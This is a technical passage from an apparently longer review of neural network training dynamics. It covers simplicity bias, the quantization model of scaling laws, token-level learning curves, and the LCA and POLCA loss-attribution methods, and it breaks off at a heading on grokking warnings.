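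The researchers then trained a standard transformer on the real articles to fill in hidden words, and measured its loss on the clones. The losses on all the clones were close for about 20 passes through the data. The losses on low-order clones levelled off after about 60 passes, while the loss on high-order text kept falling. On TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, the loss on the third-order clone changed little after 10,000 steps, the loss on the ninth-order clone levelled off after 30,000, and the loss on the 33rd-order clone was still falling at 100,000. A small GPT-style model, which predicts the next token, learned in the same order.

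These curves flatten instead of forming a U, possibly because the sampling procedure started from real passages and replaced one token at a time. Rende and colleagues cannot rule out that some correlations from those passages remained, which might have kept the finer features from becoming misleading.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen found the same order on natural sentences in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025). At each of 1,418 language model checkpoints, they compared the probabilities the model gave to words with the n-gram probabilities in the training data. The correlation peaked first for single words, then for pairs, and so on up to runs of five. The correlations with short n-grams fell after their early peaks, and they fell furthest in the largest models. The order was the same in the transformer, Mamba and RWKV architectures,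 although the Mamba and RWKV models were small and trained only briefly.

Michaelov and colleagues also predicted the models' log-probabilities from three quantities: a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the context. At their peak during training, these accounted for 86 to 98 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. The share then fell but never dropped below half, even in the largest models. The models also kept giving common words higher probabilities than their 5-gram probabilities would justify.

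This kind of correlation does not prove that a model computes n-grams internally. Chang and Bergen (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Bigram Subnetworks* by identifying weights in transformer language models that are necessary and sufficient for bigram predictions.

### A different bias from spectral bias

Spectral bias concerns the function a network learns, while the distributional simplicity bias concerns which statistics of the data influence that function. In Refinetti and colleagues' single-unit network, the boundary between the classes was a straight line throughout training, but its direction came to depend on higher-order statistics.

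The order of a statistic is also different from image frequency. Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, split images into waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). In images whose statistics are the same everywhere in the frame, the amplitudes determine the covariances, while the phases affect only higher-order statistics, such as those produced by edges. They trained a two-layer network to distinguish cotton from lace in patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and tested it on patches with the phases swapped between the two classes. The swap hardly affected performance at first, but later the network did worse on the swapped patches, which means it had begun to use the phases. It learned amplitudes before phases, regardless of the waves' frequency.

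Image frequency can still affect how quickly a network learns higher-order statistics. In natural images, low frequencies have much larger amplitudes than high ones. Ricci and colleagues compared two training sets whose classes differed only in phase. One set had equal amplitudes at all frequencies, and the other had the amplitudes typical of natural images. Networks learned much sooner from the second set.

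### Do networks simply learn frequent patterns first?

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper calling for a science of training dynamics, suggest that the two biases may share a cause. Networks may simply favour patterns that occur often, and low-order and low-frequency patterns may be common either in nature or because of how people collect data.

In text, a short pattern is always at least as common as any longer pattern that contains it. "New York City", for example, cannot occur more often than "New York". Experiments that compare n-grams in ordinary text therefore can't show whether networks favour short patterns because they are short or because they are common. For images, Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, argue that the structure of the data is crucial to explaining why networks generalise. Brightness, for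 instance, usually changes slowly within an object and sharply at its edges. This supports the objection's premise about nature, but it doesn't show that networks respond to frequency alone.

Frequency matters among patterns of the same order. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that language models learn facts after a long plateau, whose course depends on how often different entities appear in the data. Li and colleagues' attention model likewise learned to use rare subjects later than common relations.

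But the order of a statistic can matter even when two signals are equally frequent. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, analysed a one-unit network that learns to remove noise from data. Every example contains two signals, one visible in the covariances and the other only in higher-order statistics. For data with d dimensions, they proved that the number of examples the network needs grows roughly as d for the first signal and at least as d³ for the second. Going from 10 dimensions to 100 would multiply the examples needed by about 10 for the first signal and by at least 1,000 for the second.

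This result counts against frequency as the only cause, at least in that simple model. It doesn't show that order is the only cause either, because if the strengths of the two signals are correlated across examples, the number of examples needed to learn the second also grows only as d.

Attempts to remove coarse information from real datasets have given less clear answers. In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) edited images so that all classes had the same mean, which slowed learning in every architecture they tried. When they equalised the covariances too, simple feedforward networks learned more slowly still, but ConvNeXt and Swin networks improved suddenly after about 16 passes and ended with a lower loss than on unedited images. The edit was different for each class, so it had added information about the label to the higher-order statistics. The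 result for means doesn't settle the question either, because removing useful information should slow learning whether or not networks learn coarse statistics first.

A pattern's frequency and complexity may both affect whether a network learns it. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that a network adopts a complex feature only when the feature shortens the description of the data by more than the length of the feature's own description. Frequent patterns shorten the data's description more, while complicated ones need longer descriptions themselves. But the theory predicts how the choice of features changes with the amount of training data, not with the training step.

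A decisive control would vary order and frequency independently in the training data. For example, artificial text could follow two rules. In the pair rule, X always follows A and Y always follows B. In the triple rule, the two preceding tokens are each C or D at random, and the next token is X if they match and Y if they differ. Seeing only one of those two tokens doesn't help to predict whether X or Y comes next, so the network cannot learn part of the triple rule from pairs.

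The pair rule has two patterns (A and B) and the triple rule has four (CC, DD, CD and DC). If each pattern is equally frequent, the triple rule applies twice as often and offers twice the total reduction in loss, so frequency alone would give the pair rule no advantage. If networks still learned the pair rule first, frequency would not explain their preference for low order. If they didn't, the objection would gain support. Making the triple rule steadily more common would also show how much extra frequency offsets one extra token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* considers controlled changes to training data potentially the strongest evidence, but notes that their cost makes them uncommon at realistic scale.

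## Is a language model's smooth loss curve made of many sudden events?

A language model's smooth loss curve may be made of many sudden events, but the evidence is much stronger for small artificial tasks than for language. Networks trained on hundreds of logic tasks learn each one suddenly while their average loss falls smoothly. In language models, S-shaped curves fitted to each token's loss can together reproduce the aggregate curve, and many tokens seem to improve within a short interval. But other tokens improve gradually, in several stages or not at all. A smooth power law can also arise without any discrete skills.

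### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that what a network learns consists of discrete skills, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, or a procedure such as continuing a numbered list. They assume that a network has either learned a quantum or not, that it learns the most useful quanta first, and that the frequencies with which predictions depend on the quanta follow a power law.

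Let quantum k be the k-th most common. The probability that a random token needs it is then

pₖ = k^(−(1+α)) / ζ

where α is a positive number and ζ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that each token needs only one quantum, and that learning this quantum lowers the token's loss by a fixed amount Δ. Once the network has learned the first K quanta, the loss above its floor is Δ times the total probability of the rest:

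L(K) − L_floor = Δ Σ_{k>K} pₖ ≈ (Δ/ζ) ∫_K^∞ k^(−(1+α)) dk = (Δ/αζ) K^(−α)

In the earlier example, where skill frequencies were proportional to 1/k², α is 1. Exponents for language are much smaller. Michaud and colleagues found that the loss of the Pythia language models fell as the number of weights raised to the power −0.083. If α is 0.083, halving the remaining loss takes about 4,200 times as many quanta.

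Nobody can count the quanta in a language model directly, so the quantization model needs further assumptions to predict how the loss depends on measurable quantities.

| What limits learning | Assumption | Quanta learned, in proportion to | Loss above the floor, in proportion to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights N | Every quantum takes up the same number of weights | N | N^(−α) |
| Number of training examples D, each used many times | A quantum needs a minimum number of relevant examples | D^(1/(1+α)) | D^(−α/(1+α)) |
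| Number of training steps S | The learning time of quantum k is proportional to 1/pₖ | S^(1/(1+α)) | S^(−α/(1+α)) |

The assumption about training steps is doubtful. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model predicts the exponent for weights accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for steps. The paper's alternative "Domino" model, in which skills are learned one after another, gives the same exponent for both. That is closer to published results, although the paper doesn't present the Domino model as a full account either.

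The quantization model also treats weights and data as separate limits. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) combines them in one formula, in which both determine how many skills a model can learn. The benefit of a larger model therefore depends on how much unique data is available.

### Hundreds of parity tasks

To test the model, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset that satisfies its assumptions. Each input has 100 random bits and a label that selects one of 500 subtasks. The answer to each subtask is the parity of three particular bits, meaning whether an odd number of them are 1. Subtask frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4.

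The researchers trained networks with one hidden layer on this mixture. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, roughly in order from the most frequent subtask to the least. The average loss fell approximately as a power law in network size, data and training steps. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, solved a simplified model of this setup in which weights multiply each other, as in Saxe and colleagues' linear network. The model's S-shaped curves, with one fitted parameter, match how a two-layer network learns the subtasks.

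Minniti and colleagues measured how much averaging smooths out the drops. Each of their 64 tasks was to compute the parity of two bits, and the most common task appeared 64 times as often as the rarest. The fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the median task's drop.

The rank correlation between a task's frequency and its learning time was −0.80, where −1 would mean the network learned the tasks strictly from most to least common. In four repeat runs, with new starting weights or a new assignment of frequencies to tasks, the correlation was weaker, between −0.63 and −0.77. All the tasks involved two bits, so something other than frequency and the number of bits must affect the order of learning.

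### Demand and conditional complexity

Minniti and colleagues explain the order of learning with two quantities. The demand for a skill, p, is the share of examples that need it. Gradient descent follows the average gradient over all examples, and only the examples that need a skill consistently push the weights towards it. Progress per step is therefore about ηps, where η is the learning rate and s is the average slope, among those examples, in the direction that builds the skill. If the weights have to move a distance d before the skill works reliably, its learning time is

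T ≈ d/(ηps) = κ/(ηp), where κ = d/s

The number κ is the skill's conditional complexity. It is conditional because it depends on what the network can already do. Computing x⁸ is hard to learn from scratch, but a network that can already square a number only has to square three times in a row.

A network can therefore learn a rarer skill before a more common one. Suppose skill A has a demand of 0.1 and a complexity of 1, while skill B has a demand of 0.2 and a complexity of 4. With η = 1, A takes 10 units of time and B takes 20. If knowing A reduces B's complexity to 1, the network needs only 5 more units to learn B after learning A.

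But a network doesn't always build on a simpler skill. In another experiment, the answer to each "child" task combined a new parity with the answer to a "parent" task. When child tasks appeared 1.1 times as often as parent tasks, the network learned the parent first in all 96 cases. When they appeared five times as often, it learned the child first in 73 of the 96, apparently without using the parent.

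### Losses that fall like a staircase

Performance on a task that needs two skills can improve in two steps. Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 32 tasks in which the answer is 0 if two parities are both 1, and 1 otherwise. Each task had one parity of its own and one that it shared with seven other tasks.

Information theory gives the lowest possible loss at each stage. The answer is 1 three quarters of the time, so a network that has learned neither parity has a loss of at least 0.81 bits (cross-entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm has base 2). A network that has learned one parity can predict the answer with certainty when that parity is 0. When it is 1, both answers are equally likely and the loss is at least 1 bit, so the lowest possible average loss is 0.5 bits. A network that has learned both parities can reach zero loss.

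The researchers followed one of these tasks. The network learned its specific parity by step 750, and the loss then stayed near 0.5 bits for more than 10,000 steps, until the network learned the shared parity. Eight tasks depended on the shared parity, but it involved three bits instead of one, so learning it late is consistent with a higher conditional complexity. This was a single run, and Minniti and colleagues caution that the loss levels alone don't show how the network computes its answer.

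Minniti and colleagues also built larger task hierarchies designed to have an α of 0.20, 0.25 or 0.34. When they varied the network's width, the fitted exponents were 0.20, 0.26 and 0.32. The results for training data were less stable, because the slope flattened in the later half of every fitted range. They have not tested their theory on a language model.

### Looking for quanta in a language model

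Michaud and colleagues recorded the losses of Pythia language models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens, and the results were much less tidy than for parity. On the parity dataset, a network has either solved a subtask or not, but the language models' losses did not split into two such groups. Losses near zero were the most common, but the mean depended mainly on tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits.

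On some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size. Michaud and colleagues call these tokens monogenic, after traits that depend on a single gene. The loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. If quanta exist, these tokens must be polygenic, meaning they depend on several quanta.

To find individual quanta, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly. They grouped tokens whose losses had similar gradients, assuming that similar gradients indicate a shared mechanism. Many groups made sense, such as one in which the model had to continue a sequence of numbers. But *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) notes that quanta found this way often don't correspond to interpretable skills, and that the theory usually treats skills as independent although many depend on one another.

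The sizes of the groups offer a rough check on the power law. If α is 0.083, group size should be proportional to rank raised to the power −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two are compatible, but that uncertainty is more than twice α. If the measured exponent were exactly right, α would be 0.24, and halving the remaining loss would take 18 times as many quanta rather than 4,200 times as many.

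### Fitting a curve to every token

Wang and colleagues followed individual tokens during training, at a much larger scale. They considered three explanations for the power law in the aggregate loss:

- It comes from the training process as a whole, such as the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule or noise.
- The loss on each token itself falls as a power law.
- The network learns different tokens at different times, and the number of tokens it learns at each stage gives the curve its shape.

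In their main run, the researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. The model was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token. They saved the loss on every token of a fixed validation set at many checkpoints, then fitted the S-shaped curve from the start of this report to each token's losses. The fit gives the size Δ of the drop, its sharpness s and the learning time τ. They allowed Δ to be negative because losses can also rise.

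The average of the fitted curves closely matched the real validation loss. In two extra runs with different random seeds, the losses on the example tokens dropped at similar times and in similar ways. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the training process is not the main cause of the drops. They also reject the idea that each token's loss follows a power law, because the example losses stay level, drop and then level off again.

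The slope of the fitted curve shows when a token contributes to the fall in aggregate loss:

−dℓ/dt = Δ · s · σ(z) · [1 − σ(z)], where z = s(t − τ)

This is a pulse centred on τ with a total area of Δ. The middle 80 per cent of the drop takes 4.4/s steps.

The fits and the pulses both use linear steps because the formula contains t − τ rather than log t − log τ. This affects what counts as sudden. A drop that lasts 5,000 steps is half as long as the training so far if centred on step 10,000, but only 2.5 per cent as long if centred on step 200,000, so the second drop would look much steeper on a logarithmic axis.

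### The learning-time spectrum

Wang and colleagues sorted the tokens into 40 groups by learning time and found that the average pulse had nearly the same shape in every group. This is surprising, because in Saxe and colleagues' linear network, modes that start later also take more steps to rise.

If all the pulses have the same shape, only their timing differs. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced each token's pulse with the average pulse g, which gives

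−dL/dt ≈ Σ_τ p(τ) g(t − τ)

Here p(τ) is the learning-time spectrum, the share of tokens with learning time τ. The sum is a convolution. It places a copy of the pulse at each learning time, scales each copy by the share of tokens learned then, and adds them up.

Suppose that a pulse lowers a token's loss by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 in three successive intervals, and that 40, 20 and 10 per cent of tokens have pulses centred on intervals 1, 2 and 3 respectively. In interval 2, the average loss falls by 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.18.

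The measured spectrum roughly followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and progressively fewer later. Convolving it with the average pulse closely reproduced the rate at which the validation loss fell. The quantization model predicts such a spectrum. If learning time is proportional to 1/pₖ, the share of tokens learned at time τ falls as τ^(−(1 + α/(1+α))), and summing the tokens still to be learned gives the power law for training steps in the table above.

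The researchers also trained a 290-million-weight model 50 times, on 1 billion to 35 billion tokens, and 60 models of about 400 million to 6 billion weights on 10 billion tokens each. The same method reproduced the curves of loss against data and model size. In these comparisons, however, a token's "learning time" is an amount of data or a model size, so a drop is a difference between separately trained models, not an event within one run.

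The result doesn't require a mixture of experts. In a small ordinary transformer, the method accounted for 95.5 to 98.8 per cent of the variance in the rate of loss reduction across four combinations of training data and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens).

The order of learning was consistent with earlier work on word patterns. The model learned common tokens before rare ones, and tokens it could predict from a short context before those that needed a long one. Tokens from books, papers and general web pages came early on average, while those from code came last.

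Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether the spectrum shapes the loss curve by training a transformer on an artificial task, arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths. When every length was equally common, the network mastered the short expressions first, and the average loss fell almost in a straight line instead of following a power law. The theory predicts this when learning times are spread more evenly.

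### Reweighting the training data

Learning times can also help choose training data. Wang and colleagues first trained a reference model with 290 million weights and estimated learning times for a billion candidate tokens. They ranked text samples by the share of tokens with learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800. Then they resumed training from step 2,000 with more of the highest-ranked samples and fewer of the lowest-ranked ones.

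Validation loss fell 11 per cent faster than with the original mixture. But the fitted floor of the training loss was higher, so a mixture that helps at one stage may not be best for the whole of training.

Further tests on the arithmetic task suggest why it worked. The researchers resumed training at three points and raised the share of examples that the reference run had learned at a particular stage. Examples that the network was about to learn helped most, while those from much earlier or later stages made little difference. Moving 10 percentage points of the data to the best-timed examples let the network reach a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast. As a result, the network learned most validation examples earlier, but their losses dropped no more sharply than before.

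These experiments show that learning times are useful, but they don't show that learning is sudden, because a token whose loss declines slowly between steps 2,000 and 3,800 is also worth training on during that period.

### Could the fits create the transitions?

A good fit to an S-shaped curve doesn't by itself prove that the drop was sudden. The curve always has a centre, so fitting it gives even a gradual decline a learning time. The close match to the aggregate loss doesn't prove it either, because Wang and colleagues reconstructed the average of the same token losses they had fitted, and a sum of many S-shaped curves can approximate almost any smooth decline.

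*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* also studied individual tokens but reached a different conclusion. It trained OLMo-2 language models on several amounts of data and found that token losses were often noisy and had no obvious common shape, although power laws fitted a substantial fraction of the tokens well. The familiar power law for the aggregate loss appeared only after averaging over enough tokens.

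The two studies may disagree partly because both an S-shaped curve and a power law can fit noisy losses. A fairer test would compare the two curves on the same tokens, at checkpoints left out of the fit. Wang and colleagues have released the losses of a million tokens, which should make this possible.

Michaud and colleagues warned that some of the sharp drops they saw between model sizes could be noise, because they had only one run of each size. The extra runs by Wang and colleagues reduce this worry for drops during training. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* also found that the course of a token's loss was reproducible, but this doesn't show that the loss fell suddenly, because a gradual decline can be reproducible too.

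A learning time means little for some tokens. Wang and colleagues distinguish tokens whose entire drop in loss happens during the run from tokens that are already improving at the start, are still improving at the end, or are never learned. When two runs on the arithmetic task used different training mixtures, only 5,955 of 10,000 validation examples had a drop within the observed range in both runs.

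### A power law without skills

Even if every fit were perfect, the power law might have another cause. In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive a power law from softmax and cross-entropy alone. They study a one-layer network that learns to copy the probabilities of another network, which assigns nearly all the probability to one option for most inputs.

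To become equally certain, the first network has to make its scores larger. Let β be the typical size of its scores. The network is still unsure only where its two best options are nearly tied, and the share of such inputs shrinks as 1/β, so the loss does too. The slope of the loss with respect to β is then proportional to 1/β², and gradient descent gives

dβ/dt ∝ 1/β², so β ∝ t^(1/3) and L ∝ t^(−1/3)

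The exponent of 1/3 doesn't depend on how often different skills occur. It applies only while the scores are large but still much smaller than those of the network being copied. Liu and colleagues report that the losses of the Pythia models also follow this law during training.

This mechanism can even make predictions on different inputs improve at different times, although the network is making only one gradual change. If the scores of two options are half as far apart relative to the others, the network takes eight times as long to reach the same certainty. Agreement between random seeds can't rule out this explanation, because the same differences in timing would appear in every run.

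### Several skills in one token

A single S-shaped curve can describe only one drop. Wang and colleagues suggest that a token becomes easy when the network has learned the last of the patterns needed to predict it. But in the staircase experiment, the network lowered its loss to 0.5 bits by learning one parity, long before it learned the other. A fit with one drop would miss one of these steps or blend the two.

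Minniti and colleagues also tried to describe a small transformer as a set of skills that are either on or off for each prediction. The transformer learned to write numbers in words, such as "three hundred forty six" for 346. They measured how much the weight updates in each layer helped each prediction at each stage of training. In the three layers, 13 on-off components accounted for 45 to 53 per cent of the variation in these measurements, while 13 components that could take any value, positive or negative, accounted for 75 to 79 per cent. Treating skills as all-or-nothing therefore leaves out much of the learning, even on a task with simple rules.

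Michaud and colleagues write that their riskiest assumption is probably universal discreteness, the idea that everything a model learns comes in discrete units, or quanta. Language models seem to typically improve gradually, they write, and for most tokens a smooth process could explain this more simply than a large number of quanta. If a token's loss falls from 4 to 2 in twenty separate drops of 0.1, ordinary noise would make the decline look continuous. Distinguishing these small drops from a smooth decline requires more than the token's loss, such as splitting each change in loss by direction in weight space.

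## What does splitting the loss by direction in weight space reveal?

Splitting the loss by direction in weight space can reveal several separate improvements on one example, even if the example's total loss declines smoothly. In a small network that learned addition, this split isolated the skill of carrying, which the ordinary losses did not. But the method's developers have not tested whether movement along these directions produces the skills. A related method uses only the movement of the weights. One author reports that it can signal sudden generalization in advance, but the evidence comes from small models and is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

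### Crediting each weight

A network with a million weights is a point in a space with a million dimensions, and each training step moves the point. Loss Change Allocation (LCA), which Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *LCA*, divides the resulting change in loss among the weights. Each weight's share is its slope times its movement:

share of weight i = (∂L/∂θᵢ) · Δθᵢ

A negative share means the weight's movement lowered the loss. The shares add up to the exact change only if the slopes stay constant during the step. Suppose the loss is θ²/2 and a step moves θ from 1 to 0.5. The slope at the start is 1, so the formula gives a change of −0.5. The true change is −0.375, because the slope shrinks to 0.5 along the way.

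Lan and colleagues reduce this error by averaging the slopes at the start, middle and end of the step, counting the middle one four times. Here the average is (1 + 4 × 0.75 + 0.5)/6 = 0.75, which gives exactly −0.375. They divide steps further where necessary, and keep the total error over a training run below 1 per cent. The method is slow because every slope has to be computed from the whole training set instead of a small batch.

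The researchers applied LCA to four small image networks. At a typical step, only 50 to 58 per cent of the weights that affected the loss lowered it. Most weights kept switching between lowering and raising the loss. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a weight reversed direction every 6.7 steps on average. Over the whole run, the first and last layers of this network raised the loss, and training went better when they froze the last layer at its random starting values.

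### Curvature and the Hessian

The slopes change during a step because the loss surface is curved. The Hessian is the matrix that measures this curvature. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for weight i changes as weight j moves. For example, the Hessian of the loss w₁² + w₁w₂ + w₂² is the matrix from the earlier examples, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its eigenvalues of 3 and 1 mean that the loss curves three times as strongly when both weights rise together as when one rises and the other falls. A Hessian's top eigenvectors, the ones with the largest eigenvalues, are the directions of strongest curvature.

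The Hessian has a row for every weight, whereas the NTK has a row for every training example. For a network with 9.5 million weights, the Hessian would have about 90 trillion entries, so researchers never write it out. They compute its product with one vector at a time, which is enough to find the top eigenvectors.

### How POLCA works

Kangaslahti and colleagues extended LCA with Projection-Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), which assigns changes in loss to directions in weight space instead of single weights, and does so separately for each example. This should help with tokens that depend on several skills, which clustering by token loss alone cannot separate.

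The researchers first build a basis from a series of saved checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, they find the top eigenvector of the Hessian. At each later checkpoint, they remove the directions already in the basis from the Hessian and add the top eigenvector of what remains. They chose these directions because they expected strong curvature to mark places where the network distinguishes between examples.

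Next, they estimate how much each direction b contributed to the change in each example's loss between checkpoints:

change along b ≈ (b·∇ℓ)(b·Δθ) + ½λ(b·Δθ)²

Here ℓ is the loss on the example, Δθ is the movement of the weights, and λ is the curvature of ℓ along b. The first term is slope times movement, as in LCA, and the second corrects for curvature. In the earlier example, the two terms are −0.5 and +0.125, which add up to the true change. Calculating λ for every example would take too much computation, so the researchers instead take the average curvature along b and scale it by how much the example's slope changed compared with the average slope. The running total of these changes in loss is the example's projected loss along b.

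Strong curvature can also mean that the weights are bouncing between the sides of a valley without making progress. The researchers therefore discard any direction along which the average projected loss rises over the full training run. For each remaining direction, they also drop the examples whose projected loss rises.

Finally, they cluster the projected-loss curves by shape. They do this separately for each direction, so one token can belong to several clusters.

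### Two drops inside a smooth decline

Even a network with two weights can have a smooth loss that hides two drops. Let the directions be the orthogonal unit vectors b₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and b₂ = (0.8, −0.6), and suppose the weights move 0.1 along each direction in every interval. The slopes in the table are averages over each interval, so no curvature correction is needed. The token's loss starts at 2.0.

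| Interval | Slope along b₁ | Slope along b₂ | Projected loss along b₁ | Projected loss along b₂ | Token's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | −4 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | −1 | −3 | −0.9 | −0.4 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0 | −4 | −0.9 | −0.8 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 0 | −1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0.2 |

The token's loss falls by 0.4 in each interval from 2 to 5. The projected loss along b₁ falls mostly in intervals 2 and 3, and the projected loss along b₂ falls mostly in intervals 4 and 5.

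The two drops appear only in a basis that matches them, so splitting the loss by single weights would not show them. In interval 3, the gradient is −3b₁ − b₂ = (−2.6, −1.8) and the weights move by 0.1b₁ + 0.1b₂ = (0.14, 0.02). LCA gives the first weight a share of −0.364 and the second a share of −0.036. Over intervals 2 to 5, the first weight's shares are −0.34, −0.36, −0.42 and −0.45, so its curve is nearly as smooth as the token's loss.

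### Carrying in three-digit addition

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried POLCA on a three-layer, 9.5-million-weight transformer that learned to add two three-digit numbers. They followed 5,000 output digits from 1,250 sums. Each digit has a position, from thousands to ones, and some digits need a carry. In 907 + 526 = 1433, for example, the tens digit needs a carry because 7 + 6 is more than 9.

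When the researchers clustered the ordinary loss curves, they mostly recovered the digits' positions. In the cluster with the highest share of carries, only 51 per cent of the digits needed one. Nearly half of all tens and hundreds digits need a carry if the numbers are random, so this clustering barely separated carries from other digits. When they clustered the projected losses, carries made up 97 per cent of the best cluster. LCA, applied to the 50 largest weights, reached 79 per cent.

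They also counted hidden breakthroughs, meaning breakthroughs that happen after the ordinary loss has levelled off. To date a breakthrough on a curve f, they look for the step t with the largest value of

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

This compares the change just after t with the change just before it. A cluster has a hidden breakthrough if the average date for its members is later than a threshold τ. In the addition experiment, Δ was 100 steps and τ was step 1,000, when the average loss plateaued. Hidden breakthroughs occurred in 35.5 per cent of the POLCA clusters, compared with 1.9 per cent for LCA and none for the ordinary losses.

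The definition requires a change to be late but doesn't require it to be sudden. Like the S-shaped fits to token losses, it assigns a date even to a gradual decline. For a falling loss, the published formula also picks out the point where a drop levels off rather than where it begins, so a drop that started before step 1,000 could count as hidden. The count of zero for ordinary losses means little, because the researchers chose τ as the point where those losses stop changing.

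### Grammar in English text

The second experiment used a three-layer transformer with 40 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. The researchers followed 12,600 tokens along 30 directions and discarded the four along which the average projected loss rose. They labelled each cluster of tokens by the parts of speech of its tokens and of the three tokens before each one. Of the 26 remaining directions, 22 had at least one cluster that a simple label could describe.

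The example clusters that Kangaslahti and colleagues show mostly reflect grammar or layout. One contains commas that close a parenthetical phrase, and another contains line breaks between paragraphs. A third contains words such as "from" that follow the first clause of a sentence. The projected loss for this third cluster drops while the ordinary losses of the same tokens change smoothly. Clusters based on ordinary losses showed breakthroughs only very early in training.

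The projected loss fell for some clusters while it rose for others. Along one direction, it fell for appositive phrases, which rename the noun before them, and rose for similar-looking phrases that do not, such as items in a list. At other times the pattern reversed, but the falls were generally larger than the rises.

The English results are harder to assess than those for addition. Whether a digit involves carrying has a definite answer, but the researchers refined the English labels by hand after looking at the ten examples nearest each cluster's centre.

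### How far to trust the directions

Some results depend on the choice of basis more than others do. Kangaslahti and colleagues repeated the addition analysis with two other bases, one made of random directions and one built from the same checkpoints in shuffled order.

| Basis | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian eigenvectors | 97% | 35.5% |
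| Hessian eigenvectors, shuffled checkpoints | 86% | 30.4% |
| Random directions | 90% | 3.1% |

Even random directions produced a cluster that was 90 per cent carries, so the network doesn't seem to store carrying in one special direction that only the Hessian can find. Splitting each example's loss along many directions may be enough to find such a cluster. Fifty directions also give many more chances of finding a good cluster than a single set of ordinary loss curves. The late breakthroughs, however, almost disappeared with random directions. The Hessian basis may reveal real events that random directions blur, or directions of strong curvature may tend to produce late changes whether or not the network is learning anything new.

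The approximation is another source of doubt. Fifty directions are a tiny part of a space with 9.5 million dimensions, and the researchers do not report how closely the projected losses add up to the ordinary loss. This matters especially for hidden breakthroughs, where a token's own loss is flat while its projected loss along one direction drops. Either its loss rose along other directions or the drop is an error in the estimate, and adding up the contributions would help to tell which. The curvature correction made little difference, since the best cluster was still 95 per cent carries without it. But in the English experiment the checkpoints were 200 steps apart, and the slopes could change a good deal between them.

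The method needs Hessian eigenvectors, a gradient for every example and frequent checkpoints, so for now it is practical only for small models. Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest that bases that take less compute might work for larger models, because carrying also appeared in the other two bases. The method can also be used only after training has finished, because its basis includes directions from late checkpoints.

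The researchers did not test the clusters causally. They could have undone the movement along the carrying direction and checked whether the network failed at carries but still added other digits correctly. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) reports this kind of test for different hidden changes, the intermediate steps of an algorithm that its networks learned before the loss fell. Removing individual steps from the trained networks damaged performance. POLCA might well miss such steps when they first form, because they do not yet lower the loss, which leaves little change to divide up.

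### The spectrum of recent weight updates

One can also study the directions in which the weights move without using the loss. One way is to stack the last ten weight updates as the rows of a matrix and compute its singular values. A large singular value means that several updates share a direction. For example, the updates (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) move the first weight in the same direction and the second in opposite directions. The singular value is 1.41 for the shared movement and 0.14 for the opposing movement.

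This needs only saved weights, unlike measures based on the NTK, which also need gradients. Yongzhong Xu (not the Xu of the frequency principle) has used it in several 2026 papers to study grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later suddenly becomes accurate on new ones. The training loss is already close to zero by then and cannot be used to predict the improvement.

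In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained transformers with about 290,000 weights on modular arithmetic, such as finding the remainder when a + b is divided by 97. Xu used weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, and did three runs on each of four operations. The networks grokked after roughly 2,000 to 3,700 steps. Xu also measured the gap between the squares of the second and third singular values of the updates. In all 12 runs, this gap was much smaller at grokking than at its earlier peak, on average by a factor of 40. Only one of 12 comparison runs without weight decay showed such a fall, and that network also grokked, at step 41,700.

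The two groups also differed in weight decay, which changes the updates directly, so the comparison doesn't show that the gap predicts grokking. A better comparison would use networks that have weight decay but never grok. Xu had such networks for two operations, but the gap analysis covers only the four operations that grokked. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) extends the count to 24 of 24 grokking runs and 1 of 24 comparison runs, but the groups still differ in weight decay. In two of the added tasks, the gap also shrank in the comparison runs, though more gradually.

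### Warnings 600 to 1,700 steps ahead

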